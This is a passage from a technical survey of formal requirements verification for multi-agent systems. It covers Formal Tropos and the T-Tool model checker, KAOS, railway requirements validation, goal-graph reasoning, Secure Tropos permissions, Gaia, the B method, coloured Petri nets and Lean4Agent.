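∀ a : Answer (F ∃ pe : PassExam (pe.exam = a.exam ∧
  pe.actor = a.dependee))
```

It fails in a run with two students. One of them wants to pass the exam, which is enough for the teacher to give it. The teacher then also waits for an answer from the other, who has no interest in the exam. With a single student in the model, this fault cannot appear. The repair is a creation condition on Answer:

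```
∃ p : PassExam (p.actor = dependee ∧ p.exam = exam)
```

Now the teacher expects an answer only from a student who already wants to pass. This condition is stricter than the assertion, which would also allow a student to commit after the teacher has started waiting. The condition assumes that the teacher knows what each student wants. Fuxman and colleagues conclude that the organisation needs a way to register for exams, which the original diagram doesn't include.

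After adding several constraints, they use possibilities to test whether the model still allows what it should. A basic one is that some student passes a course. A run with a real exam and a passing mark satisfies it, but so would a course without exams, so an analyst should read the example run, not just check that one exists. A more demanding possibility is that a student fails an exam and later passes the course. A mark cannot change once the student has it, so she needs another Mark. The model allows several marks for one exam, but the creation condition on Mark only requires some answer to that exam, so the teacher could give the new mark on the old answer without a resit.

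### When a repair forbids too much

In the insurance example, the insurer wants to pay only for repairs that really happened. The analyst therefore asserts that if the insurer has covered a claim and the car runs, somebody has carried out a repair for that claim. The assertion fails because a customer with policies from two companies can claim from both for the same breakdown, repair the car once and collect twice. The first attempted fix allows payment only if a repair for the same claim is finished, but this excludes a legitimate case.

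That conflicts with a possibility. Some cars are beyond repair, and the insurer should still pay for those. So the condition becomes "there is a finished repair for this claim, or the car never runs again":

```
∃ rep : RepairCar (rep.cl = cl ∧ Fulfilled(rep)) ∨ G ¬cl.car.runsOK
```

The possibility then passes, but the published constraints don't fully exclude the fraud. The customer can still open two repairs for the same broken car, one for each claim. Both repairs count as finished when the car runs, and both insurers pay. The paper describes the fix as preliminary.

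The phrase "never runs again" is also a problem in practice. A model checker can evaluate it by examining whole executions of the model, but an insurer has to decide whether to pay without knowing the future. A real procedure would need an observable condition, such as an appraiser's report that the car is a write-off.

### What comes from KAOS

The formulas draw on KAOS (Keep All Objectives Satisfied), an older method for deriving requirements from goals. As van Lamsweerde explains in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), KAOS goals carry keywords such as Achieve, Maintain and Avoid, each standing for a temporal logic pattern. The formal layer is optional, and analysts typically use it only for critical parts of a system.

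KAOS and Formal Tropos use "achieve" differently. In KAOS, an Achieve goal requires that whenever some condition p holds, the target q eventually holds. For example, a train on one block of track must eventually reach the next. In Formal Tropos, the mode only determines when an actor may count a goal as fulfilled.

KAOS also has patterns for splitting goals, which researchers have already proved correct. For the train, an analyst might write two subgoals: a train moves on if the signal is "go", and the signal eventually becomes "go". The matching pattern shows that a third is missing, namely that the train stays on its block until it reaches the next one. Formal Tropos has translation rules instead of these patterns, and an analyst finds a missing requirement when an unwanted run turns up.

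KAOS goes further in considering what each agent can know. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (2003), an analyst may assign a goal to an agent only if that agent can observe and control the relevant variables. In their example, a nuclear plant's safety software should inject coolant when water pressure is low, except during normal start-up or cool-down. The software cannot detect which phase the plant is in, so the analyst adds buttons that let a human operator block and reset the injection. The same test would have revealed that the insurer needed to see the future and the teacher needed to know who wants to pass.

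Formal Tropos takes its network of actors from i*. KAOS assigns responsibility for goals to agents, while a dependency between actors also records who wants the goal achieved and who is harmed if it fails. Much of this detail has no logical effect, however. Yu's four types of dependency follow the same rules, and a program analysing the model does not distinguish between them.

### What the analyst has to add

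The exam model that Fuxman and colleagues tested has 33 classes and 229 constraints, although its diagram has only two actors. In their experience, most constraints are implicit in the diagram, and applying the rules systematically makes a first version much easier to write. They were developing a tool to extract that version semi-automatically.

The analyst still has to correct the derived constraints and add any that are specific to the setting: that marks don't change at will, that answers come before marks, and that teachers know who has registered. Assertions and possibilities mostly come from stakeholders, who may find it easier to describe an unacceptable case than to define a rule. In the insurance example, they could not define an "unreasonable" claim but could describe one, such as a claim with no proof of repair.

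The modeller must also decide what it means to fulfil a softgoal, because softgoals have no clear test of success. In the exam model, the softgoal FairMarking has an attribute called `satisfied`, but the goal can be fulfilled even if this attribute is false. Fulfilment seems to mean that the student has made up her mind about the marking, and `satisfied` records her verdict. The model can therefore specify when she is able to judge, but it contains no criterion for fairness.

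The diagram and formulas also have to be developed together, since a run such as the one with the uninterested student can show that something is missing from the diagram. In *Agent-oriented modeling by interleaving formal and informal specification*, Perini, Pistore and colleagues (2003) propose moving back and forth between the two throughout the work. They use formal analysis to help the analyst find and refine requirements, validate them with users and manage later changes. Their example is a technology transfer project in agriculture.

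## Checking a Formal Tropos specification

The T-Tool, which Fuxman and colleagues built on the model checker NuSMV, produces runs like those that exposed faults in the exam model. The analyst gives it a Formal Tropos specification and an upper limit on the number of instances of each class, such as one teacher and two students. The tool needs this limit because the specification allows any number of students, but NuSMV can search only a finite number of states.

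### From the specification to NuSMV

The T-Tool first translates the specification into a simpler intermediate language. The translation drops distinctions that don't affect runs, such as the one between a goal and a task, and spells out what Formal Tropos leaves implicit. For example, the class Mark gets ordinary attributes for the student and the teacher, and a true-or-false attribute called `fulfilled`. The keyword `constant` becomes a formula, which for an exam requires that its course stay the same from each state to the next.

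In Formal Tropos, a fulfilment condition belongs to a class, and the class's mode determines when it applies. The intermediate language has only a flat list of formulas, so the translation adds the timing to each one. For a fulfilment condition p of a class D, the rule for `achieve` becomes

∀ d : D ((d.fulfilled ∧ ¬Y d.fulfilled) → p).

The left side expresses the predicate JustFulfilled because it is true only in the state where `fulfilled` changes from false to true. The rule for `maintain` keeps its form, but the new attribute replaces the predicate Fulfilled.

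The student's dependency on the teacher for a mark has the mode `achieve`, so the teacher must have finished the initial marking by the time the student receives the mark. Under `achieve`, a condition that has become true can become false again in the next state, which is why a student in the early exam model could pass an exam and then lose her passing mark.

The second stage produces a model for NuSMV, which cannot create new objects during a run. The T-Tool therefore sets aside variables for every instance that the limits allow, including a flag that records whether the instance exists yet. Quantifiers range only over instances whose flag is true. With a limit of two answers, for example, "some answer is fulfilled" becomes

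(a₁.exists ∧ a₁.fulfilled) ∨ (a₂.exists ∧ a₂.fulfilled).

If NuSMV finds a counterexample, the T-Tool translates it back into Formal Tropos terms, so the analyst never has to read these variables. Fuxman and colleagues also wanted the intermediate language to work with other checkers and other requirements languages, such as KAOS.

### Animation, consistency, possibilities and assertions

An analyst can use the T-Tool in four ways:

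| Use | What the tool does | What the analyst supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | Offers the valid next states, one step at a time | A choice at each step |
| Consistency check | Looks for a run that satisfies every constraint | Only the instance limits |
| Possibility check | Looks for a run that satisfies the constraints and also a stated formula | The formula |
| Assertion check | Looks for a run that satisfies the constraints and violates a stated formula | The formula |

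The consistency check has two stricter versions. One looks for a run in which every instance that the limits allow eventually exists. If the analyst allows two marks but only one goal of getting a passing mark, this check fails, because each such goal has at most one mark. This failure comes from the limits, not the requirements. The other version looks for a run in which every instance of a particular goal or dependency arises and is fulfilled. Either version can fail on a sound specification, and the analyst can skip a check that doesn't suit the model.

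The last three uses all depend on whether a certain run exists. The constraints C₁ to Cₙ together imply an assertion A exactly when no run satisfies C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ ¬A, so any such run is a counterexample to A. A possibility P holds when some run satisfies C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ P.

The consistency check is pure verification, since it needs no knowledge of exams. Animation is validation, because the program has no standard to compare the runs with and a person has to recognise the ones that make no sense. Possibility and assertion checks combine the two. The program verifies whether the model has the stated property, but only a stakeholder can confirm that the property is right. If an assertion fails, the stakeholder also has to decide whether the counterexample shows a missing constraint or a case that the assertion wrongly forbids.

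All four uses found faults in the exam model. Animation showed that students could try to take an exam that no teacher was giving. A consistency check showed that two students could not study the same course. Other checks found that a student who declared an intention to take an exam and did not turn up could stop the teacher from ever finishing it. In another case, a student who had received a mark could not judge whether the marking was fair because she was waiting for a marking scheme from the wrong teacher.

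### Decision diagrams and bounded search

NuSMV can look for a run in two ways. The older way uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a whole set of states as one graph of yes-or-no tests on variables. For example, the set of states in which at least one of ten students has handed in an answer has 1,023 combinations, but its BDD needs only ten tests, because testing can stop at the first "yes". The checker computes all the successors of a set in one operation and stops when no new states appear. The result is complete for the chosen instance limits. However, some sets have no compact diagram, and the search then runs out of time or memory.

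The other way is bounded model checking. The checker copies every variable once for each state of a run and writes a single formula that is true if the copies form a valid run with the desired property. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. To represent an infinite run, the formula can let the last state lead back to an earlier one. If the solver finds no such values, a longer run with the property may still exist.

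Bounded search is the natural choice for checking possibilities, because one example is enough to confirm a possibility and most examples are short. If the search finds no example within 5 to 10 steps, Fuxman and colleagues suggest stopping and looking for the problem by inspection or animation. For assertions, bounded search is useful as a first try at finding a counterexample, but a proof requires BDDs.

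### The exam experiment

The 2004 experiment compared these methods on an intermediate version of the exam model, which had 33 classes and 229 constraints and still contained some faults. The smallest of the three sizes tested had one instance of each class and 477 true-or-false variables. The middle size had two students, each with their own goals and tasks, but only one teacher and one course. The largest had two instances of each class and 1,077 variables. Doubling the instances more than doubled the variables, presumably because an attribute that refers to an exam must then identify one of two.

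Each test could use up to one hour and 1 GB of memory on a 700 MHz computer, and bounded searches stopped at length 10. The table shows the results for two possibilities and two assertions. The "reduced" rows use only part of the model.

| Property | Method | One of each class | Two of some classes | Two of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: a student can pass a course | Bounded | Example of length 3 (9.4 s) | Example of length 3 (55.7 s) | Example of length 3 (860 s) |
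| | BDD | Example of length 3 (1,786 s) | Out of time | Out of memory |
| P4: a teacher can expect an answer from a student who never commits to the exam | Bounded | No example up to length 10 (105 s) | No example up to length 10 (2,143 s) | No example up to length 4, then out of time |
| | BDD | Impossible (1,626 s) | Out of time | Out of memory |
| A1: a student can pass an exam only once | Bounded | No counterexample up to length 10 (100 s) | No counterexample up to length 10 (1,086 s) | Not reported |
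| | BDD | Proved (1,298 s) | Out of time | Not reported |
| | BDD, reduced | Proved (0.3 s) | Proved (30.8 s) | Not reported |
| A2: every mark has a corresponding answer | Bounded | No counterexample up to length 10 (111 s) | Counterexample of length 3 (57.6 s) | Not reported |
| | BDD | Proved (1,295 s) | Out of time | Not reported |
| | BDD, reduced | Proved (44 s) | Counterexample of length 7 (757 s) | Not reported |

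Bounded search found the example for P1 about 190 times faster than BDDs in the smallest model, and it was the only method that worked on the full model once some classes had two instances.

P4 failed because of a fault in the property itself. The researchers had assumed that the teacher knows which students want to pass, and they removed P4 from the final specification. The proof that P4 is impossible covers only the model with one student. The situation could not have arisen there anyway, because the teacher gives an exam only if some student wants to pass it. The bounded search with two students is better evidence, and it found no example up to length 10.

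### A fault that needs two students

A2 requires that a student who receives a mark for an exam has handed in an answer to it. With one instance of each class, a BDD-based check proved this in about 22 minutes. The proof was correct for that model, but the assertion is false with two students.

The cause was a missing creation condition on Mark. The teacher starts marking only if at least one student takes the exam. If the model has only one student, the student who takes the exam and the student who gets the mark are always the same person. With two students, a run can go like this:

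1. Both students want to pass, and the teacher gives the exam.
2. The first student hands in an answer, and the teacher finishes the initial marking.
3. The teacher gives the second student a mark.

The fulfilment condition on Mark doesn't prevent step 3, because it requires only that this teacher has finished marking this exam, regardless of whose answers the teacher marked. The creation condition from the refinement of the smaller model fixes this by requiring a fulfilled answer from the same student.

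The bounded search found this fault in less than a minute, on a model for which the complete search ran out of time. An analyst with one hour would therefore do better to run bounded searches with two instances before trying to prove anything with one instance. Bounded search alone would also have found every fault reported in the experiment's tables.

Two instances are not always enough either. Suppose the university cancels any exam with fewer than three registered students. In a model with two students, no exam would take place, so there would be no marks and every assertion about marks would pass. The consistency check that requires every mark to arise and be fulfilled would fail, which should prompt the analyst to raise the instance limit.

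### Proving an assertion from some of the constraints

To make BDDs usable on larger models, the analyst can try to prove an assertion from a few of the constraints. Every run that satisfies all 229 constraints also satisfies any ten of them, so an assertion proved from ten constraints also holds in every run of the full specification.

A counterexample doesn't carry over in this way, because it may break a constraint that the analyst left out. If the analyst checks A2 after the repair with only the fulfilment condition on Mark, NuSMV will return a run in which a student gets a mark without an answer. That run breaks the new creation condition, so the analyst adds this condition and tries again. The proof should then need little more than the rules that a mark keeps the same student, teacher and exam, and that an answer stays fulfilled once a student has handed it in. At worst, the procedure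 ends when the analyst has added back all the constraints. It works well in practice if the analyst already has an idea why the assertion should be true.

Unlike an assertion, a possibility P can be ruled out but not confirmed using only some of the constraints. If no run satisfies P together with those constraints, none satisfies P together with all of them, but an example run may violate a constraint that was left out. A reduced check could have helped with P4, for which the complete search timed out with two students. The creation condition that requires a committed student for each answer might have been enough to rule out P4 almost by itself. Fuxman and colleagues report reduced models only for assertions.

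With one instance of each class, reducing the model cut the time to check A1 from 1,298 to 0.3 seconds, but A1 is trivial at that size. It forbids a second PassExam for the same student and exam, and the limit already rules out any second PassExam. The result with two students is more impressive, because the reduced model took 30.8 seconds and the full one had not finished after an hour. The other two assertions were that a mark changes only after a petition and that an honest student cannot pass without studying. Both took seconds or less to check in the reduced model with one student, but ran out of time with two.

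Fuxman and colleagues also use "reduced" for a shortcut in which the analyst allows no instances of classes that seem irrelevant. Unlike leaving out constraints, this removes runs from the check. A proof still holds for the full specification if neither the assertion nor the remaining constraints mention the removed classes. Otherwise, the check can miss a counterexample.

### How far the results reach

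The paper's summary describes the three assertions other than A2 as correct, but with two students the tool proved only A1. It found no counterexample of length 10 or less to the assertion about petitions, and none of length 9 or less to the one about studying. These are good results for a first version of the requirements, but they are not proofs, and the fault in A2 shows that a proof with one student does not guarantee that an assertion holds with two.

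The tool also checks only the properties someone has written down. The researchers chose the exam's assertions and possibilities themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how many faults remained or how many an experienced reader would have found without the tool. A counterexample can be uninformative. When the researchers tested whether a teacher ever waits for an uncommitted student, the first run violated the assertion only because there were too few answers. After they required an answer for each student, the tool produced the useful run with the uninterested second student.

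Fuxman and colleagues admit that the exam model is tiny compared with real organisations. They expect analysts to formalise only an organisation's critical parts, which they think would be about the same size as the exam model.

Writing the formulas is laborious, but language models can now draft them. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) cites earlier work in which models generated temporal-logic specifications from software documentation and sometimes oversimplified or fabricated them. A constraint that is too weak allows extra runs, so an assertion may fail and reveal the mistake. An invented constraint removes runs, so every assertion that passed before still passes, and only a consistency or possibility check can expose it. An analyst who relies on constraints drafted by a language model should therefore write more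 possibilities than usual.

*ArgRE* (2026) describes a system in which agents negotiate requirements with one another. The system arranges the accepted requirements in a KAOS goal graph, and a program checks the graph against fixed rules. This seems closer to a static consistency check on a diagram than to a search through a system's possible runs.

### From requirements to a running process

The T-Tool checks only the requirements, so a design may still not follow a specification that passes every check. In *Requirements-Driven Verification of Web Services*, Pistore, Roveri and Busetta (2004) extended the tool to partly close this gap. They attached processes written in BPEL4WS, a language for combining programs that call one another over the internet, to tasks in a Formal Tropos specification.

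The example comes from public welfare in Trentino, Italy, where elderly citizens apply to a health agency for help such as transport or meals. The citizen's process sends a request and then waits for one of two messages. If the agency asks for more information, the process replies and waits again. If the agency sends its decision, the process records it and ends.

The designer annotates the process to link it to the requirements. One annotation, for instance, marks where the citizen has finished making the initial request. The extended T-Tool turns the process into a state machine with a variable for the current position in the code, and adds the assumption that the process eventually moves on whenever its next step is possible. NuSMV can then check whether the process obeys the constraints on the task and whether the original assertions still hold.

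The citizen's process passed every check. When the researchers removed the branch that receives the agency's questions, an assertion that the citizen eventually completes the request failed. The counterexample ended with the agency asking a question that the citizen's process could not receive. When they instead removed the branch that receives the decision, no run could complete a request, so a possibility property failed as well.

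This conformance check resembles the comparison of agents' plans with scenarios, but here the requirements are constraints on every run. The translation covered only part of BPEL4WS, omitting parallel branches and fault-handling code, where mistakes seem especially likely. The result also depends on the designer's notes. If a note marks a task as finished too early, the process could pass the check without doing the work.

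Kazhamiakin, Pistore and Roveri (2004), in *Formal Verification of Requirements using Spin*, did the same with Promela processes, which required a new way to encode Formal Tropos constraints in Promela. They report that their experiments revealed flaws in both the requirements and the processes. Both projects deal with web services, and neither checks the BDI agent plans that a Tropos design would lead to.

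### Railway requirements

The approach reached industry through the railways. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common standard that lets trains cross borders without changing control systems. Its specification is a large set of prose documents written by many people. It was still changing in 2007, when the European Railway Agency asked for a way to validate it. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting method. Marco Roveri had also worked on the T-Tool.

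Experts first split the text into fragments and sort them by type. They then formalise each fragment with class diagrams and temporal constraints, keeping a link to the original sentence. Finally, the EuRailCheck tool checks whether the fragments are consistent, allow a given scenario and guarantee a given property. These checks correspond to the T-Tool's consistency, possibility and assertion checks.

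The railway work improved on the T-Tool with a language that can describe quantities that change continuously, such as a train's position, and their rates of change. It also made failures easier to diagnose. When a possibility check fails in the T-Tool, the analyst has no run to inspect and has to search the constraints for the cause. The railway tool, EuRailCheck, can in that case return a minimal set of requirements that contradict one another.

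Cimatti and colleagues also fix the number of objects in each class before they search, although under certain restrictions a program can work out a sufficient number automatically. Their language is so expressive that no algorithm can decide every question in it. Their bounded search looks for runs that end in a loop, so it can miss valid runs that never repeat a state, such as those in which a requirement forces some number to increase forever.

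*Supporting Requirements Validation* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, 2009) reports that about thirty railway experts from different companies had used the tool by 2009. *Validation of Requirements for Hybrid Systems* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2012) reports that the project formalised a realistic part of the ETCS specification and that domain experts assessed the approach positively. This is much better evidence of usability than the exam model provides, but the 2010 paper doesn't give the number of flaws that the checks found in the specification.

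The T-Tool lacks two checks that would address some of its weaknesses, both listed in VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation*, an entry in a catalogue of validation methods. A vacuity check looks for requirements that hold for a trivial reason, such as a rule about marks that holds because nobody in the model ever gets one. A realizability check tests whether a system could meet its requirements whatever its environment does. A possibility check is weaker because it passes if there is some run in which everyone cooperates. In the insurance example, the insurer may pay for an unrepaired car only if the car will never run again. A realizability check should fail here, because no insurer can know the future when it pays. VALU3S also notes that formalising requirements takes effort and interpreting the results takes expertise.

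### The T-Tool today and the limit on instances

No recent release of the T-Tool seems to exist, although NuSMV's *Other Projects* page still lists it. But NuSMV, on which the T-Tool is built, released version 2.7.1 in September 2025, and a newer model checker, nuXmv, extends it. A designer who wants to check a Formal Tropos specification today would probably have to rebuild the translation using the published rules.

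In 2004, Fuxman and colleagues hoped that infinite-state model checking would remove the limit on the number of instances. nuXmv can now check infinite-state systems, but usually only the variables' values are unlimited in these systems. For example, a bank balance can be any size, but the number of customers is fixed. Replacing NuSMV with nuXmv would therefore help with amounts of money or distances but would not show that an assertion holds for any number of students.

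Proving a cutoff would address the problem more directly. A cutoff is a system size such that if no fault appears up to that size, none appears in any larger system. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) proves cutoffs by showing that a smaller system can imitate every larger one. For the exam, this would mean showing that any faulty run with three students has a matching faulty run with two. Deleting the third student from the run isn't always enough, because a constraint may depend on that student. For example, the teacher may have given the exam only because that student wanted to pass it. The method covers only safety properties, so it wouldn't apply to a requirement that every student eventually gets a mark.

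*Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) also covers such requirements, with a semi-automatic method for proving any property in first-order temporal logic for any number of objects. Formal Tropos constraints belong to a logic of this kind, so the method could in principle prove the repaired A2 for a class of any size. Nobody seems to have tried it on a Tropos model yet, and it would take the analyst more work than running an automatic check with a limit of two.

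## Formal extensions of other agent design methods

Designers can use Formal Tropos to answer questions about time, such as whether a student can get a mark before handing in an answer. Many design questions don't involve time, like whether two goals conflict or whether a reviewer may show a manuscript to a student. Formal Tropos also starts from a Tropos diagram, which designers using another method, such as Gaia or INGENIAS, don't have.

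### Goal graphs with conflicting goals

GR-Tool, a goal-reasoning program for Tropos, needs only a goal diagram. The designer draws goals, AND/OR decompositions and contribution links, and writes no formulas. The method comes from *Reasoning with Goal Models* (Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2002).

Every goal has two labels, one for the evidence that it is satisfied and one for the evidence that it is denied. Each label is full (F), partial (P) or none (N). A goal can have evidence on both sides. The program works out the labels from these rules:

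| Link | Satisfaction of the target | Denial of the target |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The lowest satisfaction among the subgoals | The highest denial among the subgoals |
| OR | The highest satisfaction among the subgoals | The lowest denial among the subgoals |
| +S | P if the source has any evidence of satisfaction | No effect |
| −S | No effect | P if the source has any evidence of satisfaction |

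Stronger links (++S and −−S) copy the source's full label instead of reducing it to P. The program applies the rules to the whole graph, keeps the highest label each goal has received, and repeats until nothing changes. Labels never fall, so the program stops even if the graph has loops.

Suppose the chair of the conference has drawn this graph:

- "Run the review" needs both "get enough reviews" and "notify authors on time".
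- "Get enough reviews" needs either "ask three reviewers per paper" or "let two editors read everything".
- Asking three reviewers has a −S link to notifying on time, because somebody is usually late.
- Asking three reviewers has a +S link to the softgoal "hear a range of opinions", and using two editors has a −S link to it.

The chair marks both "notify authors on time" and one of the two ways of getting reviews as fully satisfied. The table lists satisfaction first and denial second.

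| Goal | With three reviewers | With two editors |
|---|---|---|
| Get enough reviews | F, N | F, N |
| Notify authors on time | F, P | F, N |
| Run the review | F, P | F, N |
| Hear a range of opinions | P, N | N, P |

With three reviewers, there is full evidence for the main goal and partial evidence against it. Sebastiani, Giorgini and Mylopoulos, in *Simple and Minimum-Cost Satisfiability for Goal Models*, call this a medium conflict. A conflict is weak if the evidence on both sides is partial and strong if it is full on both.

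Their programs also work backwards. The designer specifies the desired labels for the top goals and which goals count as inputs, and a SAT solver looks for input labels that produce the desired ones. Four yes-or-no variables represent each goal, for full and partial satisfaction and full and partial denial. One set of formulas encodes the rules above. Another requires every label on a non-input goal to come from a link into that goal. Without this second set, the solver could label a top goal satisfied without any support from other goals.

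If the chair asks for "run the review" to be fully satisfied without conflict, the solver picks the two editors. If she also wants at least partial satisfaction of "hear a range of opinions", no solution exists, because only the three reviewers support that goal and choosing them always produces evidence against the deadline. If she allows medium conflicts, the solver picks the three reviewers. Adding a goal such as "send automatic reminders" with a + link to the deadline would not help, because evidence in favour never cancels evidence against. She would have to decide that reminders make the −S link wrong and delete it.

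Sebastiani and colleagues also analysed the goals of the public transport service in Trentino, a region of Italy. Their program found no way for the region to fully supply public transport without any conflict. Full supply required investment in services, which supported the goals of comfort and better services. Those goals counted against keeping down the cost per user, and the resulting doubt about that goal carried up to the main goal.

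In another test, no choice of inputs could fully satisfy all four of the region's main goals, even with every kind of conflict allowed. The diagram had been drawn so that every link into two of the goals, satisfying users and minimising cost per user, passed on only partial evidence, so no policy could fully satisfy them. An analyst should check for such links before telling a client that a goal is out of reach.

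The basic search program took less than a second on a laptop of the time for random extensions of the Trentino graph with up to 2,000 nodes. A version that finds the cheapest set of inputs took less than five seconds on graphs with fewer than 300 nodes.

Giorgini and colleagues also tried numbers in place of the three labels. In their invented model of a car maker, the qualitative method found partial evidence both for and against a higher return on investment, while the numerical version gave 0.8 for and 0.4 against. These numbers may be less informative than they look, because they depend on weights that the analyst has to guess and on the assumption that all the evidence is independent. In *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (2016), Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues concluded that existing goal techniques were too limited or too slow for complex problems. They moved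 to newer solvers that can also handle arithmetic and look for the best solution.

### Permission and trust in Secure Tropos

A goal graph doesn't record who is entitled to do what. Secure Tropos, whose modelling language is called SI*, adds three notions to Tropos. Ownership records which actor controls a goal, task or resource. Delegation passes a duty or an entitlement to another actor, and trust is one actor's belief about how another will behave. Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation*, split the last two:

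| | Execution ("at least") | Permission ("at most") |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The chair gives a reviewer the job of writing a review | The author lets the committee use the manuscript for reviewing and nothing else |
| Trust | The chair believes that the reviewer will deliver | The author believes that the committee won't go further |

Their tool uses Datalog, a language in which a program derives new facts from given facts and rules until no more follow. A much simplified version for the conference could have three rules:

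```
may(A, R)    if  owns(A, R)
may(B, R)    if  may(A, R) and permits(A, B, R)
fault(B, R)  if  uses(B, R) and not may(B, R)
```

Suppose the author owns the manuscript and permits the chair to use it, and the chair permits the reviewer. If the reviewer then delegates the review to a student without also granting permission to use the manuscript, the program derives a fault for the student. The reviewer could remove the fault by adding that permission, even though the author never agreed to it. To prevent this, a designer has to separate the right to use a resource from the right to grant that use to others.

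Comparing delegations with trust in the same way shows where an actor relies on another actor it doesn't trust. For those cases, Giorgini and colleagues propose a monitoring pattern, which adds a way to watch what the other actor does. In a later journal article, Giorgini, Massacci and Mylopoulos apply the approach to a health care case.

Rules like these state only whether a permission holds. They cannot express that the reviewer's permission ends when the review is submitted, because that would require a notion of time like the one in Formal Tropos.

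*A CASE Tool to Support Automated Modelling and Analysis of Security Requirements*, by Pavlidis, Islam and Mouratidis, uses a different extension that is also called Secure Tropos. This version centres on security constraints and threats and has its own design tool, so a designer looking for software should check which version a tool supports.

Similar checks now exist for language-model agents. Flandre and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Meijer in which an agent writes its whole plan of tool calls before acting. A program then traces the data through the plan and can reject plans that would send confidential data from a retrieval tool to an outside recipient.

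### Gaia roles as processes

The Gaia method treats a multi-agent system as an organisation of roles. Each role has permissions, activities that it carries out alone, protocols that involve other roles, and responsibilities. The responsibilities include a safety condition, which must always hold, and a liveness expression, which gives the permitted order of activities and protocols. The liveness expression is close to a state machine, but Gaia provides no way to check it.

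In *Requirements, Formal Verification and Model transformations of an Agent-based System*, Akhtar (2015) translated Gaia roles by hand into Finite State Processes (FSP), a notation for concurrent processes. The Labelled Transition System Analyser (LTSA), a model checker, then explores the resulting processes.

| In Gaia | Meaning | In FSP |
|---|---|---|
| x.y | x, then y | `x -> y` |
| x^ω | x again and again, forever | `X = (x -> X)` |
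| x* | x any number of times | A choice between stopping and doing x again |
| [x] | x is optional | No operator of its own |
| Protocol | Two roles interact | An action that both processes perform together |

The example is a team of robots that carry material between two storehouses on a single-lane road of nine sections. Loaded carriers have priority, and an empty carrier backs into a parking section when it meets a loaded one. The road model has 14 states, seven for the positions of a loaded carrier and seven for those of an empty one.

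One safety property, NOLOSS, requires that no material disappears in transit. In FSP, the designer writes the allowed sequences of actions as a special process, and LTSA sends every other sequence to an error state. If the system can reach that state, the property fails. Akhtar reports that the system passed and calls it exhaustively verified.

The model for NOLOSS has only three road sections, to keep the diagram small. The published listings model the road, a loaded carrier and the stock counts separately. None puts two carriers on the road at once, so they don't test the collisions that make the design difficult. In the listing for the loaded carrier, a robot that senses a collision waits and then stops, with no step that resumes its journey.

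The translation of x* can also mislead. It ends in `STOP`, so in x*.y nothing could follow the repetition unless the designer replaced `STOP` with the start of y. LTSA treats `STOP` as a deadlock, and FSP has a separate word, `END`, for a normal finish. Akhtar left the exact translation rules to later work, so another Gaia designer would have to settle such details again.

### INGENIAS and the B method

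INGENIAS is an agent design method based on metamodels, which define the elements and links that each type of diagram may contain. A program can check a diagram against its metamodel, much as the Prometheus Design Tool rejects a link between the wrong types of element. Al-Neaimi and colleagues class INGENIAS as semiformal and say that such methods guide the design process well and offer automated techniques. However, they note that checking several properties together means combining the results by hand, where mistakes are hard to spot. For example, one check might confirm that every goal has an agent and another that some agent can read the reviews, but neither would reveal that the agent that must make the decisions cannot read them.

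At the formal end, they list the B method, which describes a system by its variables, an invariant (a condition that must always hold) and the operations that change the variables. Fadil and Koning used it in 2005 to model interactions between agents. To show how it works, here is a small version of the Contract Net:

| Operation | Allowed if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bid(b) | b has received the announcement | Adds b to the set of bids |
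| Award(b) | b is in the set of bids and nobody has won yet | Makes b the winner |

The invariant is that any winner has made a bid. A designer has to prove that it holds at the start and that no operation can break it. Bid only adds to the set of bids, and Award picks only from that set, so the invariant holds for any number of bidders, whereas Spin would have to check each number separately.

The same proof would miss the late bid that Spin found in the earlier example. If Bid also required that the deadline had not passed, a slow bidder could wait forever, but the invariant would still hold because waiting does not break it. B therefore complements a deadlock check but is a poor replacement for one. Theorem provers also need experienced engineers, which is why Akhtar rejected methods of this kind.

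### Coloured Petri nets for agent coordination

In an ordinary Petri net, all tokens in a place are alike. Suppose a net for a conference system represents reviews as tokens in one place, and the step "decide" needs two of them. If one review of paper 1 and one of paper 2 have arrived, the system can decide, although neither paper has enough reviews. In a coloured Petri net, each token carries data, here the paper's number, and "decide" can require two tokens with the same number. An ordinary net would need a separate place for each paper to enforce this.

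Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025) apply coloured nets to language-model agents. According to Flandre and colleagues, these nets describe how the agents coordinate, and their tokens also carry topics for semantic processing. A designer can then reason about whether tasks occur in a valid order and whether the agents can deadlock.

A net of this kind can guarantee that a token labelled "statistics" goes to the statistics reviewer, but not that the model's label is correct. A program can also list every state only if the data comes from a small set, such as paper numbers from 1 to 20. Free text would first have to be reduced to a few categories.

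### Lean4Agent

TraceFix checks the order of messages between agents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, check whether each step of a workflow gets the information it needs. They model the workflow in Lean, the proof assistant, in three layers:

| Layer | What it checks | A fault it would find in the conference system |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The graph and its variables | A step reads a summary that no earlier step writes |
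| Meaning | Whether each step's precondition follows from what earlier steps establish | The decision step needs a summary of all the reviews, but the earlier step promises a summary of at least one |
| Run | Whether the steps in an actual run did what they promised | The summary step ran but left out the third review |

A language model reads the prose instructions for each step and writes the step's precondition and postcondition, meaning what must be true before and after it. Lean then checks that the conditions fit together. In the third layer, Lean tests the simple conditions, ordinary programs test others, and a language model judges those written only in prose.

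The second layer depends on an assumption called LLMExec, which is that the model *can* produce a result that meets a step's postcondition if the precondition holds, not that it always will. Passing therefore means that the workflow could succeed if every step went well, which is closer to checking that some run is correct than that every run is.

This layer found a fault in a software-repair workflow whose steps run without memory of earlier ones. The step that verified the fix needed evidence that existed only in the earlier conversation. In another workflow, which answers multiple-choice questions about AI papers, each judgement could influence the next.

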